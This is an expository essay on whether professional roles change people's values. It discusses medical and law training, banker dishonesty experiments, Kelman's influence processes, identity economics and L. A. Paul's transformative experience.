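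The students gave three reasons for disliking crocks. They wanted to learn what disease looks and sounds like in a living person, and crocks had no disease to observe. Examining crocks took a very long time because these patients wanted to describe every symptom and past operation. The students also hoped to make sick people well, which they could not do for someone who was not sick.

On this account, the students' contempt for crocks was a derived preference. It came partly from the wish to heal that had brought them to medical school and partly from the belief that these patients had nothing to cure. The faculty pointed out that such patients would make up much of an ordinary practice, but the students felt that after the first one, the school had nothing more to teach them about the rest. A student who later learned how to treat these patients might well stop resenting them.

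Other researchers thought the students' values really were changing. Bloom describes a study in which Leonard Eron used a questionnaire to track students' cynicism through their training. Medical students became more cynical, while law and nursing students became less so. The law students started out much more cynical than the medical students, and the two groups ended up at about the same level. Bloom also cites Gordon and Mensh, who found that final-year medical students valued benevolence less than first-year students did. Becker and Geer replied that the students were replacing naive ideas about medicine with realistic ones. This plausibly explains some of the answers about human nature, but it is less clear why a more realistic student would care less about being kind.

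Bloom also describes a rival group at Columbia University, led by Robert Merton, which thought medical schools were already turning students into doctors. Mary Jean Huntington found that with each year of school, students were more likely to say they had felt like a doctor when they last dealt with a patient. The two groups mostly studied different schools. Kansas was a state school with a traditional curriculum, while Cornell, the Columbia group's main subject, was a private school that experimented with its teaching. Bloom concludes that both descriptions were probably accurate. Students might be more likely to accept a doctor's standards if their school treats them as junior colleagues, and more likely to play it cool if it treats them as schoolboys.

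Later surveys give some support to the idea that students' ideals decline in particular ways. *Boys in White* suggests that students will become less idealistic about patients who resemble crocks. In *The loss of student idealism in the 3rd-year clinical clerkships*, a 2001 study, 88 of 96 students answered questions before and after 16 weeks on medical and surgical wards. They became less idealistic towards old people and people with chronic pain. Chronic pain often has no visible cause, so patients with it may have frustrated the students as crocks did.

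The evidence that idealism returns is weaker. *The temporal decline of idealism in two cohorts of medical students* reports how students rated the importance of various reasons for choosing medicine. In a group followed from first to third year, the average rating for making a difference in people's lives fell slightly, from 4.89 to 4.71, while job security rose from 3.80 to 4.40. Another group showed no sign of a recovery before graduation. Its rating for making a difference went from 4.83 in second year to 4.66 in fourth year, a fall that could be due to chance. But the first group's fall was small, and students in both groups still rated making a difference above job security.

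Situations may keep shaping doctors after they leave medical school. Bloom describes a study in which Osler Peterson and colleagues watched general practitioners at work in North Carolina. Among doctors aged 28 to 35, those who had done better at medical school also tended to practise better medicine. Among doctors over 35, this relationship had practically disappeared. To Bloom, the culture of the practising profession seemed to have taken over. That fits situational adjustment, but the study measured how well doctors worked rather than what they valued, and the older doctors had also trained in an earlier era.

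Even if people adjust this readily, Becker argued, they can stay the same for a long time because they build up commitments, in which interests unrelated to a line of work become tied to it. A police officer may have a pension that depends on staying until 55, a mortgage based on overtime, and a spouse whose friends are all married to other officers. She might keep doing the job in the same way for decades because she would lose too much by changing. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a deep attachment to police work.

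### Reasons that come and go

A person who is playing a role usually knows it. Ilves could tell us that she disagrees with the rules she is drafting. But some people sincerely prefer one thing at work and another at home, and role playing does not explain this well. A better explanation may be that different reasons motivate them in the two places.

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) developed a formal theory of this kind. It starts with a set of alternatives, such as the possible outcomes of a decision. The theory treats a reason as a statement that is true of some alternatives and false of others, such as "coffee is available there". A reason is motivating if it can affect how much the person wants the alternatives it is true of. For someone who craves coffee, its availability is a motivating reason to go to a café. Almost nobody cares whether the number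 of grains of sand in the world is even, so for nearly everyone that is not a motivating reason.

The set of reasons that motivate a person at a particular time is M. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of reasons against one another. It might, for instance, rank having enough food and being healthy above having neither. If M(x) stands for the motivating reasons that are true of alternative x, the person's preferences follow this rule:

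the person likes x at least as much as y if and only if M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y)

So preferences depend on the weighing relation and M. The weighing relation stays the same, but M can change, and the person's preferences may change with it. Dietrich and List (2010) say in *Where do preferences come from?* that preferences can change when new properties of the alternatives become salient.

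For example, Sato works in a city's housing office and must decide whether to accept an application for a flat that a family submitted one day after the deadline. Accepting would help a family in need, and refusing would hold every applicant to the same deadline. Sato's weighing relation ranks equal treatment above helping a family, and helping a family above having no reason at all. Both reasons motivate her at work, but when a neighbour describes an identical case in another city to her at home, only the family's need motivates her.

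| Where Sato is | Reasons that motivate her | Motivating reason for accepting | Motivating reason for refusing | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Need | Need | None | Accepting |
| At work | Need, equal treatment | Need | Equal treatment | Refusing |

Sato has the same information at home and at the office. At home she knows that other applicants met the deadline, but the fact doesn't move her. At the office she isn't just following the rules. If a friend asked her in confidence at her desk, she would say that refusing was right, whereas an official who was only playing a role would admit to finding the deadline silly.

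### Whether this counts as fixed values

Dietrich and List present their theory as an alternative to the view that fundamental preferences never change. Sato's preference about the late application changes on her way to work, even though she has learned nothing new. If the two options already describe everything that will happen, then a fundamental preference has changed, and it would change back every evening.

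She ranks equal treatment above need both at home and at work, though, so her values seem to be fixed, and her job determines which of them she acts on. This suggests that someone's fundamental preferences, which are between particular outcomes, can change while their values, which are more general concerns, stay the same.

However, a value also has to guide choices across many situations. Suppose that after ten years in the housing office, Sato cares about equal treatment at home too, when she divides chores between her children or hears about her neighbour's case. The same weighing relation may still describe all her choices, but equal treatment now guides her where it didn't before. In the terms used earlier, she has developed a new value. A person's values can therefore change while the weighing relation stays fixed, depending on how widely and how permanently the set of motivating reasons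 has changed.

It is also unclear what would have made it true that Sato ranked equal treatment above need before she joined the housing office, if equal treatment had never motivated her. Dietrich and List leave open whether the weighing relation consists of judgements about what is good or of dispositions to prefer some things to others. If Sato had never considered deadlines, she probably had no such judgement. She may have had a disposition to refuse late applications if she ever came to care about equal treatment. But then "fixed values" means only that she would react in a certain way to experiences she hadn't yet had, and almost anyone who believes that roles change values could agree with that.

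The theory does rule some things out. Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation is enough to describe a person's preferences if those preferences meet two conditions. The first is that the person is indifferent between two options whenever the same motivating reasons are true of both. The second is that their preference between two options stays the same when a new reason starts to motivate them but is true of neither option. For example, if Sato began to care about lowering rents, and neither accepting nor refusing the application would lower anyone's rent, her choice should not change. If it did, her weighing relation could not have stayed fixed.

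But an observer who is free to choose which reasons motivate Sato can explain nearly anything she does. If she accepts one late application at work, the observer can say she forgot about equal treatment that morning. Stigler and Becker face a similar objection, that they could always suppose whatever amount of human capital fits the behavior. To use the theory properly, a researcher would need separate evidence of what was on her mind, such as how she talks about the case before she decides.

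Strohmaier and Messerli point out another limit of reason-based theory. It assumes that a person can already compare all the options, so it does not cover every case in which someone gains or loses a preference. New officials often face questions they have no view on. When Sato first saw a late application, she may have neither preferred one option nor been indifferent between them, and what she learned in her first week could have given her a preference.

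People sometimes act differently at work and at home without any change in their motivating reasons. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish two kinds of context-dependent choice. In one, different properties motivate the person in different contexts, as with Sato's late application. In the other, some of the properties that matter concern the context itself. Suppose Sato turns down a bottle of wine from a man whose application she is handling, but accepts the same bottle from a friend at her birthday party. She may care about avoiding gifts from applicants in both places, in which case her values have not changed and this reason applies only at work.

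One could test these explanations by reminding Sato of her job when she is at home and seeing whether her choice changes. The reminder should give her no new information, reward or instruction, and the case should stay the same. If she then wanted to refuse the neighbour's application, salience would be the natural explanation.

### Reminding bankers that they are bankers

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal ran an experiment like this with 128 employees of a large international bank, published in 2014 as *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. The employees had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. A randomly chosen group first answered seven questions about their work, such as what they did at the bank, while the others answered seven questions about ordinary life, such as how much television they watched.

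Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win each toss, and each win was worth $20, so a banker could claim up to $200. Bankers received the money only if their total at least matched that of a person picked at random from a pilot study. Nobody could tell whether any individual was lying, but an honest group should report wins on about half its tosses.

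Bankers who had answered questions about ordinary life reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, which is close to what honest people would report. Those who had answered questions about their work reported wins on 58.2%. If they lied only about losing tosses, they reported about 16% of their losses as wins. Employees in other industries did not become less honest after answering questions about their own jobs.

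A few questions about work could hardly have given the bankers a lasting new value, and the bankers learned nothing about coins from them. Both groups came from the same bank, so the kind of people who go into banking cannot explain the difference between them. The result fits the theory of motivating reasons quite well. Perhaps the bankers cared about both money and honesty all along, and thinking about the bank made money more prominent. Bankers reminded of their work also agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success.

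That answer doesn't rule out another explanation. The questions may have reminded bankers of a belief, for instance that people at their bank admire whoever brings in the most money. The questions may also have made the task feel more like a contest, since payment depended on matching a stranger's total. Either way, the bankers' values would be the same as before, but it would be less clear that their job had made them care less about honesty, even for a moment.

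The result is also statistically fragile. The gap between the groups was 6.6 percentage points, but with only 128 people, the data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 1 to 12 points.

In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo published a much larger study, *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*. They tested 1,282 people from five populations on three continents, including bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding these bankers of their profession did not make them significantly more dishonest. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that banking cultures differ, so the original result might hold for the first bank but not for bankers in general.

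Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that selective participation might explain the difference. Researchers need a bank's permission to test its staff, and after the publicity around the first study, a bank that suspected it had a problem with honesty had good reason to refuse. The banks that agreed may therefore have been those where dishonesty was less of a problem.

This is a fair objection, since both studies depended on banks that volunteered. But it doesn't restore the original conclusion about the industry. If only some banks have a culture that encourages dishonesty, we can't infer from one bank how common such banks are. Rahwan and colleagues also worked in different countries, so national norms could explain the difference without any selection effect. And the first result may have been partly luck, as with many other experiments that used small reminders to change behaviour.

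In a later experiment, reported in *Bad bankers no more?*, Christoph Huber and Jürgen Huber (2020) gave finance professionals a chance to gain by reporting something false. Unlike the bankers in the first study, these professionals were more honest when the task was about finance than when the researchers described it in neutral terms. They may have associated finance with regulators and the duty to report accurately, while the earlier bankers associated their work with making money. The tasks differed, so this does not show that the first result was wrong. But a job involves many concerns, and a reminder of it could bring any of them to mind. A police officer putting on her uniform might think of the last person who hit her, or of her oath to treat everyone fairly.

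## How a role's standards become a person's own

A conscript may salute the flag in his first week to stay out of trouble, and thirty years later because he loves his country. If so, he has internalised one of the army's standards. People internalise a standard when they come to hold it as their own after first following it for some other reason. Internalisation is the most direct way a role could change someone's values, but it is easy to confuse with forming a habit or changing a belief.

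### Means that become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill used the love of money as an example of a means becoming an end. Money is at first desirable only for what it can buy, but some people come to want it for itself, and go on wanting more of it while they lose interest in the things it could buy. Mill explained this by association. Money helps people get so many of the things they want that they start to take pleasure in the money too. He thought the same could happen with virtue. People may at first behave well only because it brings them pleasure or protects them from pain, and later want to be good for its own sake.

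Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, so he described money as having become part of the miser's happiness. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, called this a glaring contradiction, since a man who wants money for itself wants something other than happiness. Mill's wording allows two readings, because he says that such a man is happy, or thinks he would be, just from having money. The miser's preference for money is derived if he wants it because he believes it will make him happy, but it is a new fundamental preference if he would want it without that belief. One test would be to offer him a drug that would make him equally content without the money, which he would have no reason to refuse if he wanted only happiness.

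The psychologist Gordon Allport thought most adult motives had become independent in this way. His paper *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) argued against colleagues who traced every interest back to a few instincts. A motive can outlast the need that produced it, as a tree outlasts its seed. A student may take a course because it meets at a convenient hour and then spend a lifetime on the subject. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after becoming a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when nobody would notice and the extra care costs him money.

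In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the sociologist Robert Merton described the same process in officials. An office needs its staff to apply rules reliably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials then forget what the rules are for, and following them becomes an end in itself. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who had flown Admiral Byrd over the South Pole and wanted to become an American citizen. The naturalisation bureau objected that his time in Antarctica with an American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed.

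Merton also pointed out that pensions and promotions reward officials for keeping to the rules. The officials who dealt with Balchen may have cared about the residence rule for its own sake, or they may have expected to get into trouble if they made an exception. We can't tell which from one strange decision.

### Habit as a rival explanation

These people may instead be acting only out of habit. Mill himself describes people who carry on with something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it, and says we sometimes want a thing only because we are used to pursuing it. A miser who has saved every coin for forty years may find it hard to spend one, even if he sees nothing good in having a full chest.

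Habit explains some of Allport's evidence better than new values do. In one experiment, a researcher put an irritating substance on rats' ears, and the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often a month later, when no irritation was visible. In another, rats that had learned a long and difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. These rats probably had not come to value clean ears or the longer path. Allport also cites factory workers who sped up in return for special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives ended, but they may only have got used to working faster.

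His human examples are more convincing. A habit usually depends on familiar surroundings and movements, and the banker who longs for the sea has neither in his office. The workman could be acting from habit as long as he uses the same tools on the same wood. But if his usual movements spoiled a new material, a workman who cared about doing a good job would slow down and learn to handle it.

We could test a police officer the same way. Suppose the department replaces arrests for drinking in the park with a written referral to a youth worker. An officer who made arrests out of habit might still start to make them for a few weeks, then get used to the form. An officer who valued order would want to know whether referrals keep the park quiet, and would probably complain if they didn't.

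A person can act out of habit and still hold the value behind the action. Mill thought good people need habits because feelings are too unreliable to make anyone act well every time. An experienced nurse may check a patient's wristband without thinking, yet care very much about giving the right drug to the right person.

### Kelman's experiment

In 1954 the psychologist Herbert Kelman ran an experiment that could distinguish between several of these explanations, and he reported it in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). He thought people accept influence in three ways. In compliance, they do what someone wants to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. In identification, they adopt an opinion because it belongs to a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, such as a friendship or membership of a profession. In internalisation, they accept an opinion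 because its content fits their own values.

Kelman played Black first-year college students a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's decision on segregated schools. The speaker argued that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black to preserve Black history and culture, a view most of the students were likely to disagree with. Each student heard one of four speakers, who made the same argument but had different kinds of power over the audience.

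One speaker ran a foundation that helped fund the students' college, and he made clear he would stop funding colleges whose students disagreed with him. Another was the president of a student council, who spoke for students like them. A third was a history professor and an expert on the subject. The fourth was an ordinary citizen with no special power, whom Kelman included for comparison.

The students then filled in three questionnaires. For the first, they expected the speaker to see their answers. For the second, he would not see them, but they had only just heard him. They answered the third a week or two later in a different setting, with nothing to remind them of him. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, a review of his career, summarises the results, which matched his predictions:

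| Speaker | Process | Speaker will see the answers | Unseen, but speaker in mind | Unseen, speaker not in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the foundation | Compliance | Agreement | Little agreement | Little agreement |
| Student president | Identification | Agreement | Agreement | Little agreement |
| History professor | Internalisation | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |

The design is useful because it removes one support for the new opinion at a time. If Kelman had used only the first questionnaire, all three speakers would have seemed persuasive. Police academies often have only that kind of evidence, because instructors mostly hear what recruits say to instructors. The second questionnaire identifies people who were only complying, but on its own it would have missed the students who agreed with the student president. They had nothing to gain by agreeing, yet they held the opinion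 only while they had him in mind.

Time had also passed between the second and third questionnaires, so the students may simply have forgotten the student president's views. The professor's listeners had just as long to forget, which counts against this explanation, although an expert's arguments may be easier to remember. Kelman also studied a change in students' opinions about colleges over only a week or two. A role influences people for years, so its effects could be deeper than anything he measured.

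Pressure can even hinder a deeper change in what a person believes. In his doctoral research, Kelman had twelve- and thirteen-year-olds listen to a talk about comic books that contradicted their views, then write essays. Children who were strongly instructed to agree with the talk and guaranteed a reward for doing so complied most in their essays. But children given more freedom changed their minds more, even those whose essays disagreed with the talk.

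### What internalisation leaves unchanged

By Kelman's own definition, the professor's listeners probably had not acquired a new value. Kelman (1961) argues in *Processes of Opinion Change* that people internalise an opinion because it fits the values they already have, and give it up when they come to think that something else would serve those values better. A derived preference works in almost exactly the same way. A student who already cared about Black history, and who came to believe that all-Black colleges would preserve it, would have passed all three of Kelman's tests with their values unchanged.

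This difficulty, which Checkel's Type II socialisation also raised, means that Kelman's experiment separates three ways of holding an opinion but does not show whether any of them involves a new fundamental preference. To find out, Kelman would also have had to correct the students' belief, for example by giving them good evidence that mixed colleges preserve Black history equally well.

Identification may be closer to what happens in the first years of a job. Kelman gives the example of someone who learns an occupation by imitating a person who already does it. Someone who identifies in this way believes what they say, unlike a diplomat who drafts rules she disagrees with. But they believe it only while thinking of themselves in that role, and the opinion stays separate from their other values. Sato, the housing official who cares about equal treatment at work but not at home, could have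 picked up that concern by modelling herself on a colleague.

In a later experiment, Kelman tried to produce identification and internalisation with different messages about a new programme of science teaching. One message told people that groups they liked supported the programme, so agreeing with it would align them with those groups. The other explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, which Kelman treated as an important value. The attitudes of people who heard the second message depended less on whether they were thinking of the speaker. Their attitudes were also more complex, and they applied them more readily to other issues. An opinion that someone applies to new issues in this way is starting to function as a value, even if they first held it as a means to one.

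### Two routes to a lasting change

In *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011), the psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin propose a model of how values themselves change. They start from the idea that values are stable by default. Most people rarely think about their values, so they rarely question them. People also remember events that fit their outlook and reinterpret the ones that don't. Something in a person's surroundings has to start a change in values, which can then happen automatically or through effort.

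In the automatic route, something in the situation brings a value to mind without the person noticing, so they don't resist. A recruit who hears the word "respect" twenty times a day may start to see each encounter in terms of who is showing respect to whom. In the effortful route, something makes the person question a value. Bardi and Goodwin cite experiments by Maio and Olson in which people changed how important they said a value was after explaining their reasons for it, unless they already had good reasons.

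Both automatic and effortful changes are likely to be temporary at first. An automatic change lasts only if the same cue recurs until the new way of seeing things becomes the usual one. An effortful change needs repeated challenges in the same direction to last, though one long discussion can be enough if the person works out what the new value would mean in many parts of life.

Bardi and Goodwin name five things that can set off these routes. The examples from police work are invented.

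| What sets off the change | Route | How it could affect a recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Priming, or reminders of a value | Mostly automatic | The uniform brings authority to mind every morning |
| Adaptation to a new situation | Both | Acting independently keeps causing trouble, so it comes to matter less |
| Identification with a group | Both | The recruit sees a street fight as their partner sees it |
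| Keeping one's self-image consistent | Both | After many arrests, the recruit concludes that they must care about order |
| Direct persuasion | Effortful | An instructor argues that fairness matters more than speed |

According to Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, people partly learn what they think by watching what they do, so a habit may turn into a value. A police officer who began making arrests to please his sergeant may look back on two hundred of them and conclude that he made them because he believes in the law. He may then start to act on that belief in other parts of his life. Habit and a new value are therefore not always competing explanations, because the habit may lead to the value.

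The evidence is stronger for temporary change than for lasting change. In one experiment, American and Chinese participants read a story and did a task that made them think in terms of either "I" or "we". The "I" group then rated individualistic values higher. This shows that reminders can change people's answers on a values questionnaire, but not that repeated reminders would produce a value that lasts after they stop.

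Some longer-term evidence supports adaptation. In a follow-up study, Kohn and Schooler found that workers whose jobs required self-direction valued it more ten years later. Bardi and Goodwin suggest that people generally give less weight to values they can't act on and more to those their surroundings reward. Security is an exception, because people who feel unsafe want safety more, as some of the English police trainees may have.

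Direct persuasion seems to be the weakest of the five, since people resist when they notice that someone is trying to change what they care about. It works best on values that people have no firm view about, or that they already hold. However, Bardi and Goodwin describe two studies by Krishnan in which MBA students came to care more about power and achievement, and less about other people's welfare, during their programme. The English business students who took Schwartz's survey over two years showed no such change, so studying business doesn't always have this effect.

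Bardi and Goodwin measure value change by questionnaire ratings, so some of it could be change in derived preferences. Beliefs and values do seem to affect each other. *The Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs* (Goodwin, Polek and Bardi, 2012) used data from 172 of the Polish migrants to Britain to study the belief that people behave unpredictably and that most problems have several solutions, along with three values that might be related to it, self-direction, universalism and tradition. Depending on the value, earlier beliefs predicted later changes in values, or earlier values predicted later changes in beliefs.

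In one example from the research, someone who comes to believe that powerful people exploit the weak may start to value power more. If they want power only to avoid exploitation, they would lose interest in it once they felt safe.

### From outside pressure to a motive of one's own

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which divides internalisation into steps. Suppose a law student spends every evening reading cases. At first she does it because her professor questions students without warning (external regulation). Later she does it because she would feel ashamed to arrive unprepared, even if nobody questioned her (introjection). Then she comes to think that careful reading is important because it makes her a better lawyer (identified regulation). Finally, it fits with the other things she cares about, such as taking people's problems seriously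 (integrated regulation). Despite its name, identified regulation is closer to Kelman's internalisation than to his identification.

Okafor does the same reading throughout, and only her reason changes. She might reach the last step without acquiring a new value, if she has always cared about taking people seriously and now sees how reading cases helps her do it. Or the reading might have taught her to care about precision for its own sake. The theory describes how fully someone has accepted a reason, not whether the reason is new to them.

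Kennon Sheldon and Lawrence Krieger applied the theory to American law students in *Does Legal Education Have Undermining Effects on Law Students?* (2004), which followed students from the start of law school. Over the first year, the students became less happy and less interested in their studies for their own sake. They also came to care less about serving the community and more about appearance and image. So both their motives and their ratings of broad life goals changed, and they moved toward goals that law schools would not advertise.

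This is some of the better evidence that professional training can change what people care about, because it concerns the general goals of the same people over time. But it also fits Becker's idea of situational adjustment. First-year law students compete for grades and jobs, and making a good impression helps with both. They might rate image highly while their prospects depend on it, and think about it less once they have a secure position.

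In a second study, published in 2007, Sheldon and Krieger followed students at two law schools for three years. Students at both schools became less happy, but the decline was smaller at the school where students felt the faculty gave them more choice and took their point of view seriously. Students who felt this way also had more self-chosen motives for taking their first job. Like the children who wrote about comic books, these students seem to have accepted more when the people in charge pressed them less. But the study is about motives and well-being, and a graduate can freely choose a job without their values having changed since they started law school.

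### Identity in place of pay

Employers want workers to internalise a role's standards because they can't watch everyone all the time. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005) begins with the American military academy at West Point. On the first day, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their heads shaved and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. The academy wants them to think of themselves as officers above all else, so that they will feel bad if they fall short of what an officer should be.

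Akerlof and Kranton write a worker's utility as

U = ln y − e + I(c) − t(c) × |e*(c) − e|

Here y is pay and e is effort. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each extra pound matters less to someone who already earns more. The worker's social category, c, is either insider or outsider. I(c) is the satisfaction of belonging to that category, and e*(c) is how hard its members think they should work. The last term is what the worker loses by departing from that ideal, and t(c) is how much such departures bother them. Insiders think they should work hard for the firm, and outsiders think they should do as little as possible.

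Suppose a saleswoman called Reyes has a manager who can see whether she had a good month but not how hard she worked. The numbers here are invented. Working hard lowers her utility by 0.2 units and gives her an 80% chance of a good month. Doing the minimum doesn't lower her utility, but gives her only a 40% chance. She could get £2,000 a month elsewhere for no effort.

First suppose that Reyes has no feelings about the firm. Working hard raises her chance of a good month by 0.4, so a good month must be worth at least 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 more to her than a bad one. On the logarithmic scale, this means the firm must pay her about 1.65 times as much for a good month as for a bad one.

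Now suppose that she is an insider and that t is 0.5. Doing the minimum would cost her 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in self-respect, so hard work is only 0.1 worse than slacking. The gap that she needs falls to 0.25, and a good month has to pay only 1.28 times as much. If she is an outsider, she loses 0.1 by working hard, because it goes against her idea of how someone like her should behave. She then needs 2.12 times as much. Setting I(c) at zero in each case, the cheapest pay that will keep her in the job and working hard is as follows:

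| How Reyes sees herself | Pay in a bad month | Pay in a good month | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feelings about the firm | £1,637 | £2,700 | £2,487 |
| Insider | £2,000 | £2,568 | £2,454 |
| Outsider | £1,482 | £3,137 | £2,806 |

The firm would save about £350 a month by turning Reyes from an outsider into an insider, so it could afford to spend a lot on training or company dinners. If t were 1, slacking would bother her as much as effort does, and she would work hard for a flat salary of £2,443.

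Akerlof and Kranton point out that pay differs less between ranks in the American military than in companies, which fits their model. But they note that this could also be because the military can't hire senior officers from outside, so it has to pay well at the bottom to attract people who will one day be good generals. They also report that in a 1991 survey, 78% of American employees said their values were similar to their organisation's. A single survey can't show whether firms changed their workers or workers chose firms that suited them.

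Strict supervision can make identification less likely. In a second version of the model, workers whose supervisor reports on them come to see management as the other side and become outsiders, so the firm has to pay them more. This agrees with the evidence from the law schools and the comic-book essays. West Point seems to be an exception, since few places treat people more harshly. Akerlof and Kranton suggest that the harshness works because cadets have apparently agreed to it. Cadets need to explain to themselves why they put up with it, and the easiest explanation is that being an officer matters to them. If that is right, the same treatment should work less well on conscripts, who can explain that they put up with it because they were forced to serve.

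### New values or a fixed wish to fit in

Akerlof and Kranton's model uses a single function of pay, effort and social category (c), and training changes only the category. They present the model as a break with economists who keep preferences fixed, and say that West Point changes what cadets want, but Stigler and Becker could have written the same function with "identity capital" in place of c. On that reading, Reyes has always wanted to live up to the standards of whatever group she belongs to. She used to think of the firm as "them" and now thinks of it as "us". Her preference for hard work comes from that wish and a new belief about who she is.

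We could test this by changing the group's standards while Reyes still belongs to it. Suppose the other insiders at the firm start misleading elderly customers and see this as part of being a good colleague. If Reyes only wants to live up to her group's ideal, she should start misleading customers too, as soon as she realises the ideal has changed. If she has come to care about honest work for its own sake, she will object, and may even go to the newspapers and lose all her friends at the firm. We could fit the model to her objection by replacing the group's ideal with one of her own, but then the wish to fit in would no longer explain what she does.

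Some people probably follow a role's standards to avoid disapproval and others because they believe in them, and one person can move from the first motive to the second. Akerlof and Kranton quote *The American Soldier*, a study of combat troops in the Second World War. New soldiers tried to look brave so that their comrades wouldn't ridicule them, and later felt the same demand as a matter of conscience. A soldier who has reached that point may still act bravely when alone, or among men who would rather run away.

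Akerlof and Kranton's example of a loyal civilian worker is harder to classify. Shirley made photocopies at a Philadelphia law firm for a company the study calls Reproco. When a lawyer insulted her, she kept her temper by reminding herself that she was "a Reproco person". Her patience depended on the role, though perhaps not on a reward. If she would answer back when a stranger insulted her on the bus home, her patience at work came from identification in Kelman's sense.

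## Choosing to become someone with different values

Tanaka, a youth worker, is thinking of joining the police. She cares a great deal about being patient with teenagers. Two of her former colleagues felt the same way before they joined, but both now care more about order and say they are happy. Tanaka suspects she would end up like them, and she doesn't know whether to count that for or against applying.

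People usually justify a choice by showing how it serves things they already care about. Tanaka can justify becoming an officer this way by pointing to the salary, which would pay her rent. She can't point to the satisfaction an officer gets from a quiet street, because a quiet street doesn't mean much to her yet. But she might feel that satisfaction for the next thirty years, so it would be strange to leave it out of her decision.

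### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that many of life's biggest choices involve transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first part with her example of durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate and that reminds some of them of dead rats. Such descriptions don't tell someone who has never eaten durian what it tastes like or whether they will like it. Paul's examples of experiences that do both, in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), include joining the military and becoming a lawyer.

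Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, explains why such experiences are a problem for decision theory. To calculate an act's expected utility, a person needs a utility for each possible consequence. Paul's main example is a childless couple who try to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. She thinks that looking after other people's children isn't similar enough to help, so the couple can't assign a utility to having their own, and neither choice is rational if they base it on what they imagine.

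Paul argues that decision theorists' rules for people who know very little don't help. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A person can follow it without knowing any probabilities. For example, they might order steak in an unfamiliar restaurant because even a poor steak is edible. But they still need to know how good or bad the outcomes are. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't say how bad the worst case would be.

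If Paul is right, Tanaka has the same difficulty. She can find out the salary, but she doesn't know what it is like to have a frightened crowd look to her for instructions, or how a few years of that would change her.

The argument applies only to people whose choice depends heavily on what the new life would feel like. Villiger (2024), in a review of the debate also titled *Transformative Experience*, like Paul's book, reports that several philosophers think other considerations are often enough to settle the matter. Suppose a warehouse worker is drawn to the police by the pension. Pay and security make up 70% of his decision, and the feel of the work makes up 30%. On pay and security, he gives the police 0.8 and the warehouse 0.2. The police then score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 before he considers what the work feels like. The warehouse scores 0.14 and could reach only 0.44 if police work turned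 out to be as unpleasant as possible, so he can choose the police without knowing what the work feels like.

Paul answers, and Villiger agrees, that an experience can be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. If so, nobody can limit its weight to 30% in advance. This seems plausible for going to war, but less so for a job that people can leave after six months.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

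Paul's own solution is for Tanaka to ask whether she wants to find out what being an officer is like and who she would become. She may know the answer to that, even though she can't know whether she would enjoy being an officer. If she values the discovery itself, however it turns out, she can rationally choose to join. Paul calls this choosing for revelation.

Choosing for the sake of discovery works well for someone deciding whether to try durian, but Villiger reports that few philosophers accept it for larger choices. If an unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh everything Tanaka knows about, it could also outweigh the value of discovering it. The kind of value discovery has is also unclear. If it lies in how the discovery feels, Tanaka can't know it beforehand. If it doesn't, it is one more known consideration, like the salary, and by Paul's own argument those are not enough.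 Discovery also gives no guidance to someone choosing between two new lives, because the army would reveal as much to Tanaka as the police would.

*Choosing to be changed* adds that this way of choosing leaves out moral reasons and a person's practical identity (roughly, who they take themselves to be). Both matter when someone takes on a role with power over others. For example, most of us would not want a police officer who had joined mainly to find out how the job would change her.

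### Asking people who already know

The most obvious reply to Paul is that Tanaka can ask someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look, so a person can know that an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like.

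The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has turned this idea into a method. Someone who doesn't know the utility of an outcome can average the utilities it might have, weighting each by its probability. Suppose ten youth workers much like Tanaka became police officers. Five now rate their lives at 9 out of 10, and the other five at 3. If she is equally likely to resemble either group, her estimate is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6, which she can put into the formula.

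The number may be wrong for several reasons. People who hated the job have probably resigned, so if she asks only serving officers, the average will be too high. Sarah Moss (2018; also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) points out that such figures apply to a person only if that person can rule out belonging to some unusual group. For example, especially patient youth workers might nearly always dislike police work. Two officers who both answer 9 may also mean different things by it. But these problems are common in surveys, and she is still better off with a poor estimate than with none.

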